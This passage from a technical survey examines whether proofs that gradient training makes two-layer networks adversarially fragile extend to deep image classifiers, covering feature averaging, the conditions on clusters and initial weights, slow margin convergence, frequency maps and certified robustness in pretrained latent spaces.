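Experimenters who add a pattern to the images know exactly what has changed, so they can say more about its effect. In 2022, Guillermo Ortiz-Jiménez and co-workers did this for fast adversarial training, which saves time by attacking each image with a single gradient step. This method sometimes leads to catastrophic overfitting, in which a network that had been gaining robustness becomes vulnerable to multi-step attacks within a few training steps. When the researchers added faint, label-predicting patterns to natural images, catastrophic overfitting occurred at much smaller perturbation radii than without them.

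The training method was the same with and without the patterns, so the patterns caused the earlier failure. The training method contributed too, because adversarial training with multi-step attacks usually avoids catastrophic overfitting. The patterns were artificial, so the experiment shows that a fragile feature can trigger the failure, but not which features do so in ordinary photographs.

Added patterns can also make a network more robust. A spurious correlation links the label to something irrelevant, such as the background of a photograph. It can improve robustness as long as the test images share it, because a small perturbation can't easily change a large background. Mazda Moayeri and co-workers reported at NeurIPS in 2022 that adversarially trained networks rely on backgrounds more than standard ones do, which can hurt their performance when the correlation changes.

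In the two-feature example, suppose the data also include a third feature with mean *y* and standard deviation 0.1, which might represent a background. Standard training gives it a weight of 100 and leaves the other weights at 4 and 250, so the average score rises from 29 to 129. Without the third feature, an attack of 0.12 per feature cut accuracy to 39%. The same attack now lowers the score by 42, which leaves the average more than seven standard deviations on the correct side of the decision boundary. The network is robust even though it gives the fragile feature the same weight as before. If the background stops matching the label at test time, the network becomes less accurate and less robust.

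## How far the two-layer proofs reach deep networks

The clearest cases of a learning algorithm causing fragility are proofs about two-layer networks on artificial data. Vardi and colleagues proved that training produces fragile networks when the training points are nearly orthogonal, Frei and colleagues when the data form nearly orthogonal clusters, and Li and colleagues when gradient descent runs on clusters for a finite number of steps. Min and Vidal proved that changing the activation function makes the trained network robust on the same kind of data. Practical networks have tens of layers, sort photographs into ten or a thousand classes, and stop training on a schedule. Whether the proofs explain their fragility depends on which assumptions these networks meet and on what happens when an assumption fails.

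### Nearly orthogonal points and clusters

The theorem of Vardi and colleagues applies to at most (*d* + 1)/(3(*p* + 1)) training points in *d* dimensions, where every point has length √d and *p* is the largest inner product between two of them. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so the theorem would cover at most 1,024 images even if they were exactly orthogonal, while the CIFAR-10 training set has 50,000.

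Real images also overlap far too much. Prach and Lampert found that 16 of the 3,072 principal components hold 72% of the variance in CIFAR-10. After subtracting the average image, the root-mean-square inner product of two unrelated images is therefore at least 0.72/√16, or 18%, of their mean squared length. Setting *p* to 18% of *d* lowers the limit to fewer than two images. Vardi and colleagues also proved a version that limits only the number of points with the smallest margin, but Frei and colleagues point out that it is unclear in advance when that limit is likely to hold.

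The cluster theorem sets no upper limit on the number of images, but it requires very tight clusters. With ten exactly orthogonal centres in 3,072 dimensions, the condition of Frei and colleagues allows noise with a standard deviation of about 0.017 per coordinate. That noise has a length of about 0.9, compared with 55 for each centre. Photographs in a class that tight would be near-copies of one picture. With a noise standard deviation of 1, the condition holds for ten clusters only above roughly 50 million dimensions.

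These conditions are probably much stricter than they need to be. Li and colleagues simulated ten clusters in 3,072 dimensions with a noise standard deviation of 1. Feature averaging persisted when they halved or doubled the signal-to-noise ratio, and when the lengths of the cluster centres ranged from 0.6 to 1.4 times the standard length. They also let the centres overlap slightly, with cosines of up to 0.009. But for ten clusters, the condition of Frei and colleagues already allows cosines of nearly 0.01, so this simulation doesn't test classes that have much in common, such as cats and dogs.

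### The number of clusters

It isn't clear how many clusters photographs form, if any. This matters because, with *k* orthogonal clusters, averaging makes a network fail at a distance √(k/2) times smaller than the best classifier does.

For ten clusters the factor is only 2.2, but on CIFAR-10 adversarial training multiplied the radius at which robust accuracy falls to 50% by about 6.5. Averaging would need about 85 clusters to produce a factor that large. A deep network may well combine that many features, but they would have to be much finer than the ten classes, and we would have to find them to test the explanation.

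### Perturbation norm and number of classes

The proofs measure perturbations by Euclidean length, while most benchmarks limit the change to each pixel. This difference seems harmless. In the example with 100 clusters in 10,000 dimensions, the network with one thresholded neuron per cluster withstands a Euclidean change of about 71. A change of ε in every coordinate has Euclidean length 100ε, so it also withstands changes of about 0.7 per coordinate. The averaging network fails at roughly 0.1 per coordinate if the cluster centres are spread evenly over the coordinates.

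The restriction to two classes matters more. When Li and colleagues gave every cluster its own label, gradient descent learned the clusters separately and the network became robust. A CIFAR-10 network already has ten labels, so by the same reasoning it should keep the ten classes apart and average only features within a class, such as those of different dog breeds. Standard ten-class networks are still fragile, and averaging across classes can't be the reason. Averaging within classes could explain it, but the experiments that merge five classes into one don't test that.

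### Starting weights and the output layer

Vardi et al. and Frei et al. train both layers and assume nothing about the starting weights except that training from them eventually reaches a small loss. The finite-time theorem of Li et al. fixes the output layer and needs tiny starting weights. For ten clusters in 3,072 dimensions, ignoring constant factors, it requires a step size below about 10<sup>−7</sup> and starting weights with a standard deviation of about 10<sup>−6</sup>. He initialization, a standard scheme for ReLU networks, uses a standard deviation of about 0.026.

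The simulations work with larger values, but only up to a point. Li and colleagues varied the standard deviation of the starting weights from 0.00001 to 0.001 and the step size from 0.0001 to 0.01, and concluded that averaging needs both to be small. In their proof, if the weights begin near zero, the first gradient step makes every neuron that votes for a class respond to all of that class's training examples. The examples' margins then stay nearly equal throughout training, so every cluster has the same influence on every neuron. A neuron with larger starting weights responds to only some of the clusters at first, so its weights may not become an even average. If training continues to its limit, the theorem of Frei and colleagues applies to this network too, so it is still vulnerable to adversarial examples.

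Large initial weights can also make a network fragile, because they remain after training in directions where the data do not vary, as with the tilted boundary. In 2023, Odelia Melamed and co-workers proved that adversarial examples exist for two-layer ReLU networks when the data lie in a linear subspace with fewer dimensions than the input.

A rough calculation shows how much the starting weights matter. Suppose a network has *m* neurons with fixed output weights of ±1/√m, and its other weights start with a standard deviation of 1/√d. If ℓ of the *d* directions are missing from the data and an input activates half the neurons, the output changes by about

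$$\sqrt{\frac{\ell}{2d}}$$

per unit of distance moved in the best missing direction, whatever the width. With 2,560 of 3,072 directions missing, this is 0.65. If the output on an input of length 55 is 5, a change of length 8 is then enough to flip the answer. With starting weights ten times smaller, the change would have to be about 77 long, which is more than the input itself.

CIFAR-10 nearly fits this setting, since 2,560 of its principal components together account for only 2% of the variance. But Prach and Lampert's standard network could classify most test images from those components alone. A network trained on real photographs therefore receives gradients in those directions and learns to use them, which the subspace model rules out. Weight decay, which is common in practice, also shrinks any part of the initial weights that gradients from the data don't maintain.

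### Training to the limit

The theorems of Vardi and colleagues and Frei and colleagues describe the network that gradient flow approaches after infinite time. Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026), in *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*, asked how quickly ordinary gradient descent approaches such a limit. They chose the smallest problem they could, with two training points on a line, −1 in class −1 and +1 in class +1, and a network with two ReLU neurons:

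$$\Phi(x)=\max(0,\,w_1x+b_1)-\max(0,\,w_2x+b_2).$$

The output weights are fixed and the loss is exponential. The most robust boundary is at 0, a distance of 1 from each point. Unlike on the clustered data, gradient flow reaches the most robust solution here, so any remaining gap comes from training time.

Once every point is on the correct side, each neuron soon responds to only one of the two points. The boundary is then at

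$$x^*=\frac{b_2-b_1}{w_1-w_2}.$$

At each step, *w*<sub>1</sub> and *b*<sub>1</sub> increase by the same amount, while *w*<sub>2</sub> falls by as much as *b*<sub>2</sub> rises. The numerator settles at a constant that depends on the starting weights. If both thresholds start at zero, as is usual, that constant is half the sum of the two starting weights. The denominator grows only logarithmically with the number of steps, because each gradient shrinks exponentially as the outputs grow. Smorodinsky and colleagues proved that, for almost every starting point with a loss below 0.5, the gap between the network's robustness and the best possible shrinks at a rate of exactly 1/ln(*t*), where *t* is the number of steps.

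Suppose *w*<sub>1</sub> starts at 2.5, *w*<sub>2</sub> at −0.5 and both thresholds at 0, and the step size is 0.05. The numerator then tends to 1, and after the early steps the boundary is at about 1/(ln(0.05*t*) + 1.5). The update rules give these values:

| Steps | Distance of the boundary from its best place | Distance from the boundary to the nearest training point |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
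| 500 | 0.17 | 0.83 |
| 10,000 | 0.13 | 0.87 |
| 100,000 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| 10<sup>9</sup> | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| 10<sup>44</sup> | 0.01 | 0.99 |

The boundary starts in the best place because both thresholds are zero, and training moves it away. Further training moves it most of the way back in a feasible number of steps, but the last few hundredths would take longer than any computer could run.

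Smorodinsky and colleagues call this prohibitively slow, which is right if the aim is the exact optimum. The loss of robustness is small, however. In the example the network never withstands less than 83% of the best possible change, whereas averaging over 100 clusters leaves a network with 14% of it. Their finite-time theorem also guarantees only a small gap. For starting weights in a certain range and a step size of η, they prove that after 7/η steps the boundary is at least

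$$\frac{1}{25+5\ln(1+4\eta t)}$$

from its best place. That is never more than 0.024, and with η = 0.05 it is about 0.012 after a million steps.

They also ran 10,000 simulations with He initialization. Training succeeded in only 2,368 of them, because the two weights have to start with the right signs. The numerator settled in all of these, usually within a few hundred thousand steps. By their formula, it ends at 1 or more in about 10% of successful runs, so the example in the table is one of the worse cases. In half of the runs it should end below about 0.38, which would put the boundary within about 0.04 of its best position after 100,000 steps.

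Smorodinsky and colleagues suggest that larger networks are very unlikely to converge faster, because the same slow dynamics can arise in a small part of a larger network. They ran no experiments on larger networks. For these two points, their algebra extends to any number of neurons with fixed output weights. Let *q*<sub>1</sub> and *q*<sub>2</sub> be the network's outputs on the two points, each multiplied by its label. Once every neuron responds to at most one point, the boundary is at

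$$x^*=\frac{q_2-q_1+A-B}{q_1+q_2+A+B},$$

where *A* and *B* are constants that the weights have fixed by that time. Both outputs grow like ln(*t*) and their difference settles, so the rate is again 1/ln(*t*) unless the constants happen to cancel. On this problem, then, the suggestion is correct about the rate.

The size of the gap depends on *A* and *B*, which shrink with the starting weights. If the starting weights in the example are 100 times smaller, the boundary is never more than 0.008 from its best position. Small starting weights, which the feature-averaging theorem requires, therefore nearly remove the slow convergence in this example. The calculation doesn't cover more training points, dimensions or layers, where other neurons could move the boundary in ways that don't appear with two points.

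Faster methods exist for linear classifiers. Gradient descent with a step size scaled by the training loss approaches the best margin at a rate of 1/*t*, and a method that repeatedly rescales the weights approaches it exponentially fast. Smorodinsky and colleagues doubt that these methods carry over easily to ReLU networks, since their large steps can overshoot and permanently switch off neurons. It also isn't clear that they would reach the same solution.

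Slow convergence affects the clustered data differently, because the network that training converges to is itself fragile. Li and colleagues show that, at least under their conditions, stopping early doesn't prevent this. The weights point to the class averages early in training, after on the order of 1/η steps, and this direction makes the network fragile. Further training mainly lengthens the weights, roughly as ln(η*t*).

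### More than two layers

Some of the theory already covers deep networks. Lyu and Li proved that in homogeneous networks of any depth, gradient flow approaches a KKT point of the margin problem, and Daniel Kunin and colleagues showed a similar bias in a broader family they call quasi-homogeneous.

The fragility proofs don't extend as easily, because they rely on each first-layer neuron either raising the output on every input that activates it or lowering it on all of them. In a network with three or more layers, a first-layer neuron can raise the output on one input and lower it on another, depending on what later layers do. Its weights are still a weighted sum of training inputs, but the signs in that sum no longer follow the classes, so the argument fails.

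Results on networks with random weights do extend to several layers. Amit Daniely and Hadas Shacham in 2020, and Peter Bartlett and co-workers in 2021, proved that small adversarial perturbations exist in such ReLU networks. Li and colleagues summarize the main idea as being that a random network is approximately linear and most inputs lie close to its decision boundary. For a linear classifier whose weights point in a random direction, an input of length √d is typically about 1 away from the boundary, however large *d* is, and half of such inputs are within 0.67. In 3,072 dimensions, where √d is about 55, a distance of 0.67 is about 1% of the input's length.

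This fragility comes from the architecture and its starting weights, and exists before the network has seen any data. Frei and colleagues object that trained networks aren't random, so these results can't explain their adversarial examples. The results would still be relevant if training left much of the random function in place, as in the subspace example.

In very wide networks with a particular scaling of the weights, each weight stays close to its random starting value during training, and the trained network behaves like kernel regression. In 2022, Nikolaos Tsilivis and Julia Kempe used this connection to study adversarial examples. They visualized robust features, which look meaningful to people, and non-robust ones, which look like noise. Tsilivis, Su and Kempe used a kernel that was accurate on the original MNIST images but had almost no robustness. A network in this regime can therefore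 be fragile without having neurons that point to class averages.

The kernel description has limits. Li and colleagues note that kernel regression usually generalizes worse than real networks. The theorem of Frei and colleagues covers networks whose neurons do learn features, and its fragility result holds at any width. Sébastien Bubeck and Mark Sellke proved, under certain assumptions, that fitting training data with a smooth function takes many more parameters than just fitting the data. Frei and colleagues show that the extra parameters aren't sufficient to make a network robust.

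### Averaged weights in trained networks

The most direct evidence from deeper networks comes from measuring weights. After finding averaged weights in a small two-layer network on top of a pretrained ResNet18, Li and colleagues repeated the test with CLIP, a model trained on images paired with text. CLIP turns each image into a list of numbers called an embedding. Embeddings of CIFAR-10 images were much more similar within a class than across classes, so the cluster assumption fits better there than in pixel space. A two-layer network with 1,000 neurons again learned averaged weights when trained on the embeddings with two merged classes, but it learned separate weights when trained on all ten labels.

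This measurement supports the claim that averaging happens on realistic clustered inputs with an ordinary number of dimensions. But the two-layer part has the architecture the theory assumes, including the fixed output layer, and the researchers chose the two merged classes so that each would contain five clusters. The measurement doesn't show that averaging happens in the other layers or in an ordinary ten-class network.

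The evidence linking averaging to robustness is also indirect. Li and colleagues measured both weights and robust accuracy in the same kind of network only on the artificial data. On photographs, they measured weights in small networks on top of pretrained layers, but robust accuracy in networks trained from scratch. On MNIST, they report only robust accuracy. The gain from ten labels could also have other causes, since finer labels give the network more information about each image.

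Li and colleagues also point to work by Yossi Gandelsman and co-workers, who found that a single CLIP neuron may respond to several unrelated concepts and used this to generate misleading images. CLIP assigned a 65% probability of being a dog to an image of a cat lounging in the sun, with elephants behind it and a sign in front. The results show that neurons mix concepts and that an attacker can exploit this. They don't show that the mixing makes a network vulnerable to tiny changes, because these images differ from ordinary ones in their visible content.

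### The frequencies that networks and attacks use

In *Frequency maps reveal the correlation between Adversarial Attacks and Implicit Bias*, Basile, Karantzas and colleagues (2023) looked for implicit bias in a deeper network, a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10. They used the Fourier transform, which describes an image as a sum of waves. Low frequencies are broad patterns of light and colour, and high frequencies are fine detail.

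For each image, they trained a map while keeping the network's weights fixed. The map is a grid of numbers between 0 and 1 that multiplies the strength of each frequency. A penalty on the map's size removed every frequency the network didn't need to classify the image correctly. They then made a second map for the adversarial version of the same image, keeping only the frequencies needed to preserve the wrong answer.

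To compare the two sets of maps, they used three measures:

| Attack | Linear correlation (SVCCA) | Average cosine similarity | Intrinsic dimension correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast Minimum Norm | 0.25 | 0.49 | 0.66 |
| Projected gradient descent, 8/255 | 0.30 | 0.49 | 0.60 |

Intrinsic dimension correlation detects nonlinear relationships between two datasets. If it takes ten numbers to describe an item in one dataset, ten to describe its partner in the other, and only 14 to describe both together, the datasets share information. A third attack, DeepFool, gave similar results. The cosine similarities varied widely between images, with standard deviations above 0.25.

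Basile and colleagues conclude that the network's bias and the frequencies that attacks target are strongly correlated, but there are two reasons for caution. An image and its adversarial version are nearly identical, and the same network processes both, so some overlap between the two maps is expected whatever causes the fragility. Map entries also can't be negative, so even unrelated maps have a positive cosine similarity. Comparing each image's map with one made for a different network would give a baseline.

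The maps also don't show why a trained network relies on the frequencies they record. Gradient training might favour those frequencies, or they might predict the label in CIFAR-10. Separating these explanations would require changing the optimizer or architecture on the same images and checking whether both maps change together.

### Gaussian clusters inside a pretrained encoder

Even if photographs don't form well-separated clusters in pixel space, a deep network may arrange them that way in its inner layers. Emmanouilidis, Ding and colleagues (2026) built a classifier on this idea in *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces*. An encoder turns each image into 128 numbers, and each class forms an approximately Gaussian cluster. The classifier picks the class whose cluster best fits the image, taking into account the cluster's shape and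 how common the class is.

For exact Gaussian clusters, they derived a formula for a distance within which no change to the input can alter the answer. They also proved that when the real distribution differs from the fitted clusters, certified accuracy falls by at most √(ε/2), where ε is the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how much two distributions differ) between them. For example, a divergence of 0.02 lowers certified accuracy by at most 10 percentage points.

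The results are strong for a certified method. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy was 90.14%, and certified accuracy was 84.5% at a Euclidean radius of 0.25, 78.2% at 0.5 and 40.5% at 1.0. On ImageNet, certified accuracy at a radius of 1.0 was 45.7%. But converting a distance between embeddings into a distance between images requires knowing how much the encoder stretches distances near each image. Emmanouilidis and colleagues estimate this stretching factor instead of proving a bound on it, so the certified radius is too large if the true factor is larger than the estimate.

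This experiment shows that a network can turn photographs into approximate Gaussian clusters, and that a simple classifier on such clusters can be both accurate and robust. It doesn't show that deep networks meet the cluster assumption after standard training. Every class passed a test of whether its embeddings look Gaussian, but the researchers had trained extra layers with a loss that rewards separated, evenly shaped clusters, and for ImageNet they added a penalty on departures from a Gaussian. The encoder underneath was already robust because it came from adversarial fine-tuning of CLIP.

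The stretching factor also matters for the measurements of averaged weights. Suppose a classifier withstands a change of 5 in the embeddings. If the encoder stretches distances by a factor of 2, an attacker needs to change the image by at least 2.5. If it stretches them by a factor of 100, a change of 0.05 may be enough. With that much stretching, replacing averaged weights with specialized ones in the last layers would make little difference to the network's robustness.

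### What is proved, observed and conjectured

Researchers have proved that gradient flow on a homogeneous deep network approaches a KKT point of the margin problem once the training loss is small enough, and that many deep networks with random weights have adversarial examples close to their inputs. Neither result shows that training makes a network fragile when a robust one exists. Vardi and colleagues, Frei and colleagues, and Li and colleagues do prove this, but only for two-layer networks and for data with much simpler structure than photographs.

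Experiments go somewhat further than the proofs. Feature averaging appears in simulations well outside the proven conditions, and in two-layer networks trained on embeddings of real images. Deep networks trained on ten labels are more robust than those trained with the labels merged into two. On Richardson and Weiss's synthetic faces, networks with up to about 20 layers were fragile even though an accurate and robust classifier existed. This is the best evidence that the learning algorithm is responsible for non-robustness in networks deeper than two layers, and it holds whether or not feature averaging is the mechanism.

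The claim that averaging explains the fragility of ordinary deep networks is still a conjecture. Li and colleagues suggest that real networks combine many localized, meaningful features into one that predicts the label but is easy to disturb. They expect this combining to take more complicated forms than the plain average in their theorem. One could test the conjecture by taking a ten-class network trained end to end, looking for neurons that mix several features of one class, and separating those features without adversarial training. One would then measure whether the same network's robust accuracy rises under AutoAttack.
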